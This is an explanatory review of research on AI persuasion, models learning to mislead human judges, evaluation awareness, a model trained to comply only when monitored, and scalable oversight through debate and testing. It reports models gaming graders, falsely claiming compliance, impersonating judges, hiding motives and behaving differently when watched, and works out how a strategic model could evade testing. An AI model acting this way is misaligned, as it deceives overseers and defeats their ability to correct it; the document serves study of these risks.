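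*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate detector that had only the text. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that steered them at set points, for example towards a more expensive hotel with lower ratings. When the detector flagged manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and showed a message that people could dismiss. These warnings reduced the share of steered suggestions that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, although the detector gave about four false alarms per person. Making people write a reply before continuing did not clearly help, as they still followed 63.0% of the suggestions.

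Participants could also flag messages they thought were manipulative, but 80% never flagged any that were. The alerts changed people's decisions but didn't make them noticeably better at spotting manipulation.

### Warnings and training beforehand

A warning before the conversation can help people resist persuasion without a detector. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's political views by 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, but every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the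 results don't show whether warnings would also make people discount honest advice.

To work, a warning has to tell people something they don't already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that was campaigning for a policy. Their views moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label, probably because nearly everyone could already tell they were talking to an AI. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, the change fell to 6.3 points. Anyone can give a general warning, but this kind of disclosure depends on the campaign telling the truth.

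Warning people after they have been persuaded may do little to protect them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested 2,012 people and found that chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored books. Labels like those in online shops did not seem to be enough to make the persuasion clear. Even after the researchers explained the manipulation, the share of people who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

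Training can also prepare people by showing them weakened examples of manipulation, a method called inoculation. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that the resistance extends to arguments the training didn't cover. The evidence that it works against chatbots is weaker. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, people who read a briefing on manipulative tactics followed 60.0% of the steered suggestions, and those who also wrote an example of their own followed 59.3%. Neither figure was clearly lower than the 71.7% without help, but with only 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five earlier studies in which training helped people identify emotional manipulation, but didn't help them tell true from false unless it came with a reminder to think about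 accuracy.

### What each defence needs

| Defence | What it needs to know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising | The game's payoffs | Gives up gains from cooperation and from the opponent's mistakes |
| Anomaly detector | How ordinary opponents behave and what they usually pay | Lost deals with honest but erratic partners |
| Third-party warden | The text of the conversation and common signs of manipulation | Wrongly rejected advice, and a third party reading private conversations |
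| Advance warning | That the other side may be trying to persuade | Possibly less trust in honest advice |

Randomising suits zero-sum interactions with known payoffs, which are rare outside games and sport. A detector suits repeated dealings, where the weaker party can compare its results with what it expected. For a single conversation, a warden or a warning is more practical.

The defences also differ in how well they work once the opponent knows about them. Knowing that a player tosses a fair coin gives the opponent no advantage. Alon and colleagues' deceivers knew all about the detector and still lost some of their advantage. By contrast, the advisers in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment never saw the warden's notes, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot could not adapt to the label. A persuader that could practise against a copy of the warden might learn which kinds of pressure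 go unnoticed, much as newly trained attackers beat KataGo's improved defences.

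## Do AI systems read their overseers better than they are read?

Language models get practice at winning over human judges when developers train them on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The developer then adjusts the first model to raise the predicted ratings of its answers. This reinforces whatever earns approval, including anything that exploits the judges' mistakes.

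### Learning what judges approve

Suppose a judge either approves or rejects each answer. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers the judge approves, and f the share of wrong answers the judge approves. The overall approval rate is

ct + (1 − c)f.

Training can raise a judge's approval rate by making more of a model's answers correct or by making its wrong answers more convincing. If half the answers are correct, and the judge approves 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, it approves 60% overall. Raising the share of correct answers from 50% to 60% adds 4 percentage points to overall approval, while raising the approval rate for wrong answers from 40% to 50% adds 5. If the judge already approves 65% of wrong answers, the same increase in correct answers adds only 1.5 points. A model that is already good at passing off wrong answers therefore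 gains less approval by giving more correct ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid 45 people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Training raised the judges' approval in all three versions of the experiment but barely changed correctness.

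| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Judges in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests a judge wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. Its programs also became harder to read, which made judges rely more on testing. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

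General skill can't explain these gains, because the models got no better at the tasks. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. But a model can learn habits that work on most judges without representing a judge, just as fictitious play can predict an opponent without theory of mind. The models were also small by today's standards, and Wen and colleagues did not test how more capable judges would have done.

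### Reasoning about the grader

Researchers have since found larger models that do represent how someone will grade them. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning metagaming, after tabletop players who use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. The company doesn't consider it harmful in itself, but warns that it may not stay visible in a model's written reasoning.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

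The researchers' tool has two parts, each made from a copy of the model. One turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into text, and the other reconstructs the activity from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to capture what the activity contains. In this case, the text mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", converted the edited text back into activity and used the difference to adjust the model. Odd answers became much more common, which is good evidence that the hidden information about the reward had influenced the choice.

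In a less artificial case, Claude Mythos Preview was told during training to avoid macros (a way of automating steps in a program), but used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. The tool's text described that line as a way to mislead the grader, but the model's written output didn't mention this.

According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, in coding tasks where the risk of the model cheating the grader was high, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden signs that the model expected grading, and about 6% involved active exploitation. This mainly affected how the model presented its work, not the code itself.

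### Three measures of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently during tests, the results may be poor evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. The problem drew press attention in October 2025, when *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests.

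Researchers can count how often a model mentions a test unprompted, ask it directly whether a conversation is a test, or look for signs in its internal activity. The UK AI Security Institute used the first two methods on Claude models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes this setting. The table gives the institute's results, as reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

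| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |

O'Brien's policy overview, *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that Opus 4.6 identified tests 80% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions. But the 80% comes from choosing between two conversations, where random guessing would score 50%. The fairer comparison is between 45.5% and 2.3%, and even that doesn't show that the model conceals its awareness, because it may work out that a conversation is a test only when someone asks.

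The results also don't show how often the models mistake real conversations for tests. A rough estimate is possible if a model's suspicion that it is being tested follows one bell curve for real conversations and another of the same width for tests. The first two rows then imply that Opus 4.6 would mistake about 10% of real conversations for tests, compared with about 2% for Opus 4.5. Part of the jump from 12.5% to 45.5% may therefore come from Opus 4.6 being more likely to answer "test" in general.

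### Reading awareness from the inside

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their text tool to look for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested but didn't say so. They sampled 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the tool's text for any of them mentioned a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those the model itself never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding. The rate was under 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

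The measure rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal signals of testing and fell when they weakened them, as it should. Rewriting test prompts to sound like ordinary requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven tests. But the text can contain false claims, and a rate of 26% doesn't mean the model is 26% sure. On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the tool detected awareness less often than the model stated it, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to catch awareness in a long answer.

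The different measures often disagree about particular prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models with a linear probe, which scores internal activity along a single direction. They found the direction by comparing the activity produced by prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each model's best layer, the probe picked a test prompt over a real user's prompt more than 70% of the time.

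Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no stated awareness. The correlation between the probe's score and stated awareness stayed below 0.19 in every model. In four of the six, the highest correlation was lower than that for a random direction. Some disagreement between the two measures was likely, since stated awareness was so rare and all the prompts in this comparison came from one benchmark. The probe may also have picked up differences in subject or style between the benchmark and real conversations.

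*Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports a similar mismatch. In a set of behavioural tests, the model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns and showed clear internal signs of test awareness in 6.8%, but did both in only 0.3%. The check for internal signs therefore clearly flagged only about a quarter of the turns in which the model mentioned a test.

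To check methods that detect test recognition from a model's internal activity, researchers need to know which prompts the model has recognised as tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in words. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's earlier internal activity, but none of their methods did so reliably. These were ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate activity into likely words, and a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity.

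This fits Heidari and colleagues' result, because a probe can distinguish a benchmark from real conversations without identifying which individual prompts the model has recognised. The comparison did not include Anthropic's text tool. Donnelly and colleagues also built all the methods on the original version of Qwen, before it learned to use the sign, which may have made prediction harder.

Tests on models deliberately trained to misbehave can also overstate how well a detection method works. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected sabotaged code written by such a model. It did little better than chance at detecting errors made by their own models, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

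### What developers report about newer models

Models' stated awareness of being tested has risen again since Opus 4.6. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate than in earlier models, but "only modest behavioral effects". For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading, which the model does not always state. A higher rate of stated awareness could mean that a model recognises more tests or that it mentions them more readily.

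Even measures of stated awareness can conflict. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary, notes that Anthropic found more stated awareness in Opus 4.8 than in other recent models, while results from the open-source testing tool Petri suggested the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates awareness. It adds that the models that judged Opus 4.8 came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

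OpenAI has the same difficulty interpreting good results. Its *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's main test of this kind contained a planted shortcut, and *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. Astra may have better judgment, or it may have recognised the trap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability.

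### Does awareness change behaviour?

One way to find out is to weaken a model's internal signals that it is being tested and see how it behaves. Anthropic tried this with four signals in Opus 4.6, and only one had a clear effect. Weakening that signal caused a moderate increase in misbehaviour, mostly because the model became more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

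The near-zero results are reassuring but not conclusive, because the intervention didn't remove all of the model's awareness that it was being tested. Internal signs of that awareness remained fairly common on the blackmail test. The rise in misuse is also ambiguous, because suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a harmful request, and that suspicion could protect against misuse in real use too. Apollo Research also tested Opus 4.6, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often said it thought it was being tested.

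Other experiments found effects of different sizes. Donnelly and colleagues cite one in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

A model's behaviour can also depend on monitoring even when it doesn't suspect a test. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Kimi K2.6 a goal of helping as many people as possible over time. They also taught it to treat rules as a means to an end and to understand how oversight works. They then trained it on tasks where company policy conflicted with the user's interests, such as selling a paid plan to someone who needed only the free one.

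The reward favoured following the policy and never favoured acting differently when nobody was watching. But every training episode was monitored, and the model could discover this, so following the policy always and following it only under monitoring earned the same reward. The researchers measured the difference as

compliance when monitored − compliance when unmonitored.

Across the three tasks, this gap was 1 to 18 percentage points before the final training and 43 to 95 points after it. The model often wrote in its reasoning that breaking the policy might get it withdrawn, which would stop it from helping future users. It showed almost no sign of suspecting a test.

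The final training alone did not cause this gap. After the same training, a version of Kimi without the implanted goals showed no gap in two of the three tasks, and a smaller effect with a different motive in the third. The result held fully for one other model and partly for another, but not for Nvidia's Nemotron models. It shows that ordinary rewards can strengthen an existing tendency to behave differently under monitoring, but not how common that tendency is in models people use.

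### Recognising a test is not knowing the tester

Kimi needed to know only whether someone was monitoring it, which it could learn from a file in its working environment without knowing anything about the person. Similarly, a model can often recognise a test from its format. When Donnelly and colleagues' model had no information about whether it faced a test, it added its sign to 99.7% of answers on a standard multiple-choice exam, but to only 5.0% of answers to a set of harmful requests and 0.2% in scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct.

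It also added the sign to 14.8% of answers to real users' prompts. Some of those users may have been trying to test a chatbot, but even a much lower rate would produce mostly false alarms if tests are rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is a test, and a model flags every test along with 14.8% of real conversations. Only about 1 in 149 of its flags would be correct. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would also behave well in many real conversations.

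To exploit a particular overseer, a model would have to predict what that person will notice or approve. Wen and colleagues' programs come closest to showing this, since they passed tests that individual judges had yet to write. But no experiment described here measured both how well a model predicts its overseer's decisions and how well the overseer predicts the model's, so we don't know how large the asymmetry is. People are often poor at predicting AI systems, but overseers can rerun a model and inspect its internal activity, and the model can't do either to them.

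Most inspections still fail to uncover a model's hidden motive, even when the model has explicit beliefs about its judges' biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases of the models that score AI answers. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. An AI investigator using the researchers' text-based tool for reading internal activity discovered this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, while investigators using other such tools succeeded in less than 3%.

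## Can a less capable overseer still supervise a more capable AI?

An overseer who can't discover a model's motives may still be able to catch its bad work. Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems by less capable people or models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study it as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. They had language models play both roles and gave each model separate Elo ratings as Guard and Houdini. They compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

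### Why the slopes matter

For each role, Engels and colleagues assume that skill depends on general ability, g, in three stages:

below g₁: skill = E₁
between g₁ and g₂: skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁)
above g₂: skill = E₂

Below a general ability of g₁, a model can't play at all, like a toddler at chess, and slightly more ability makes no difference. Above g₂, it already plays as well as possible, as most adults do at tic-tac-toe. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game.

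The slope α can differ between the two roles, which affects which side benefits when both improve. Suppose a Guard wins half its games against a Houdini with 400 points more general ability. Developers then replace both with models 200 points better, so the gap is still 400. If the slope is 1 for Guards and 0.5 for Houdinis, the Guard gains 200 points of skill and the Houdini gains 100, so the Guard now wins 64% of the time. With the slopes reversed, it wins 36%. If the Houdini slope is zero, extra general ability doesn't make a Houdini harder to beat.

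Engels and colleagues found slopes close to this last case in debate, where two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, the Guard, decides which is right. On their main set of questions, more capable models were better judges but not better debaters. In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to identify and vote out a sixth player, who secretly belongs to the Mafia and eliminates one of them each night. More capable models played both roles better, but the slope was steeper for the villagers, who are the Guards in this game.

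A weak overseer can also work in stages, by checking a slightly stronger model that then checks a stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so five steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed 59% of the time. With the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success at a gap of 400 points is 51.7% in debate and 13.5% in Mafia. Tossing a coin would give the right answer in half of all debates, so the debate figure represents almost no useful supervision. The Mafia figure suggests that a favourable slope is not enough if the overseer starts too far behind.

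These estimates are rough. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so the results for a gap of 400 are extrapolations. The models are also old, and the Houdinis deceived because they were instructed to. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) adds that the debate questions did not get harder as the models improved. The better judges may simply have known more of the answers. Win rates also cannot show how much of a player's success came from modelling its opponent.

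A training experiment also suggests that an overseer's own ability may matter more than the gap between it and the model it oversees. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two very small models on school mathematics problems, rewarding answers that a judge model accepted. Across 12 pairings of judge and model, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less by the end of training, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the gap between judge and model was −0.30 and could be due to chance. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged.

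### Is checking easier than producing?

A weaker overseer can succeed if checking work is easier than producing it. Solving a hard sudoku may take an hour, but checking the finished grid takes a minute. Similarly, one failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In some trials, a second copy of the strong model, the critic, also gave its own opinion of the answer. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect answers.

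| Task | Strong model | Judge | Problems the judge could solve alone | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 14.0 |

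The two judges that solved the fewest problems were among those that gained most from a critic, so a judge can benefit from criticism of answers it could rarely have produced. Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong answers. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked its criticism. In the two pairings without a clear gain, the judges checked much less once a critic was involved and treated its objections as evidence in themselves. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

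Checking can also fail when it should be easy. In Wang's experiment, one model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model several times larger, accepted the answer. A 2025 study by Sinha and others, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that language models often struggle to show that a subtly wrong program fails, even when they can write a correct one.

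Some checks also require much the same ability as the work itself. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) tested AI judges on solutions that reached the right answer to a science problem by a shortcut instead of the analysis the problem was meant to require. The judges tended to miss shortcuts on problems too hard for them to solve.

### Setting two strong models against each other

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to make checking easier. Suppose one model gives the sum of a million numbers and a rival says it is wrong. The judge can't add up a million numbers, but can ask the first model for the sum of each half. If the total is wrong, either the two sums don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong. The rival points to a wrong half, the first model divides that half in two, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, which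 the judge can look up.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the general theorem that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial-time calculations can settle any question in PSPACE. Polynomial time means, roughly, that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, though possibly an enormous amount of time. But many real arguments don't divide into parts as neatly as a sum does, and a debater may make a false claim so complicated that neither its rival nor the judge can find the error. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced debaters might collude to deceive the judge.

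Debates between AI systems can help people correct false beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In a separate group, where a single model argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

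Some of the rise could have come from people abandoning a false belief and guessing, which would bring them to 50%. But Carro and colleagues found that 61.3% of answers were correct across this group and another that had read debates, so the debates did seem to help people reach the truth. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not help.

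Debates helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models already knew many of the answers, which left less room for improvement, but this doesn't explain why Gemma got worse.

Debate may be more useful during training, when a model would otherwise learn to exploit its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that favoured its answer. Without a critic, the solver learned to include text impersonating the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

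With debate, the model also played a critic that earned 1 − r, so the critic gained by exposing mistakes. The judge remained accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That stability matters in tasks without known answers, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

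The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit the number of words. Against a weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's answer, though letting the solver reply helped the judge. In another test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic got better at persuading the judge only slowly, even though the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions.

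Weak judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two models settle their differences step by step. For one pair of models, it beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger judges.

### When the judge already trusts the model

Overseers often know a model's answer before they start checking it. Recchia and colleagues tested how this affects people's judgement, using hard two-option questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They chose the questions so that the AI answered 75% of them correctly, and told participants that it was right most of the time but not always.

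In one study, 192 people questioned a chatbot before giving their final answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the AI's original answer. Showing people arguments for both options made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but did not clearly improve their accuracy overall.

In the other study, 106 freelancers researched 48 questions online, spending about 20 minutes on each after seeing GPT-4's answer. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened among those offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Average accuracy was 74%, or 73% for those who also received a list of AI-generated questions to investigate. Ten people who did the research without seeing the AI's answers also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 who had seen them.

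Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Another possible reason is that online searches were also misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Either way, checking a model that was usually right added almost nothing to trusting it.

An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging. People working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded mainly by answering what they already knew and trusting the model on everything else. That strategy will become less useful as models learn more of what people know.

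### What only an overseer can do

A judge who sees only a model's answers has few advantages over it. But AI developers can also restart a model from a saved state, so that it has no memory of earlier tests, and test it thousands of times. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times before using it 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and would deliberately write insecure code 1% of the time. Such an assistant would have a 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, chance of passing every test, so a clean record would be strong evidence that the assistant is safe.

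A strategic assistant would misbehave less often. Suppose it knows the company's plan but can't distinguish tests from real use, and writes insecure code with probability p each time. If the company rejects it after a single failure, the expected number of insecure programs in real use is

10,000 × p × (1 − p)^1000.

Its maximum is about 3.7, when p is 1/1,001, and would be about 0.37 with 10,000 tests. The assistant may be much more capable than the company's staff, but the company is the better modeller in one respect, because its staff can observe the assistant's choices before they rely on it, while the assistant doesn't know which choices are real.

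The advantage disappears if the assistant can recognise tests. If it recognises all of them, it can pass every test and then write insecure code in all 10,000 real uses. If it misses 1% of tests, and writes insecure code 1% of the time when it thinks the task is real, it still has about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Some Claude models have become better at recognising tests, which is therefore a serious problem for this kind of evidence.

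Recognising a test doesn't require much intelligence. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues also describe researchers who tried to keep simulated organisms from replicating quickly by checking their replication rates during test periods. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those periods and quickly at other times.

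The calculation also assumes that the company notices every piece of insecure code during testing. If it can't recognise some kinds of flaw, running more tests won't reveal them, so it still needs good judges.

### Reading a model's internals

Overseers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test, so that they know which results to distrust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool found such signs in Claude Opus 4.6. But investigators who used the tool seldom uncovered a hidden motive that had been deliberately trained into a model, so failing to find one is weak evidence that a model has none.

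Wen and colleagues' probe showed that success on models with planted behaviours can be a poor guide to success on ordinary models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites work showing that narrow training leaves clearly readable traces in a model's internal activity, and a paper which found that how researchers train such test models strongly affects how easy they are to interpret. A motive that develops gradually during ordinary training might leave less obvious traces.

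Developers can examine the training reward as well as the model. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) introduces a method for describing in plain language what a reward favours. The descriptions accounted for more than 90% of the reward's behaviour in controlled tests and for popular open-source reward models. Developers could use this method to detect a reward that favours persuasive answers over correct ones, but it doesn't show what a model has learned from that reward.

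Developers can make these readings less reliable by training a model to avoid whatever the readings detect. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues describe a similar problem with written reasoning. When OpenAI penalised a model for showing deceptive reasoning, the model learned to hide the signs but kept misbehaving. Developers may therefore need to keep some detection methods out of training, even when using them would appear to fix the problem.
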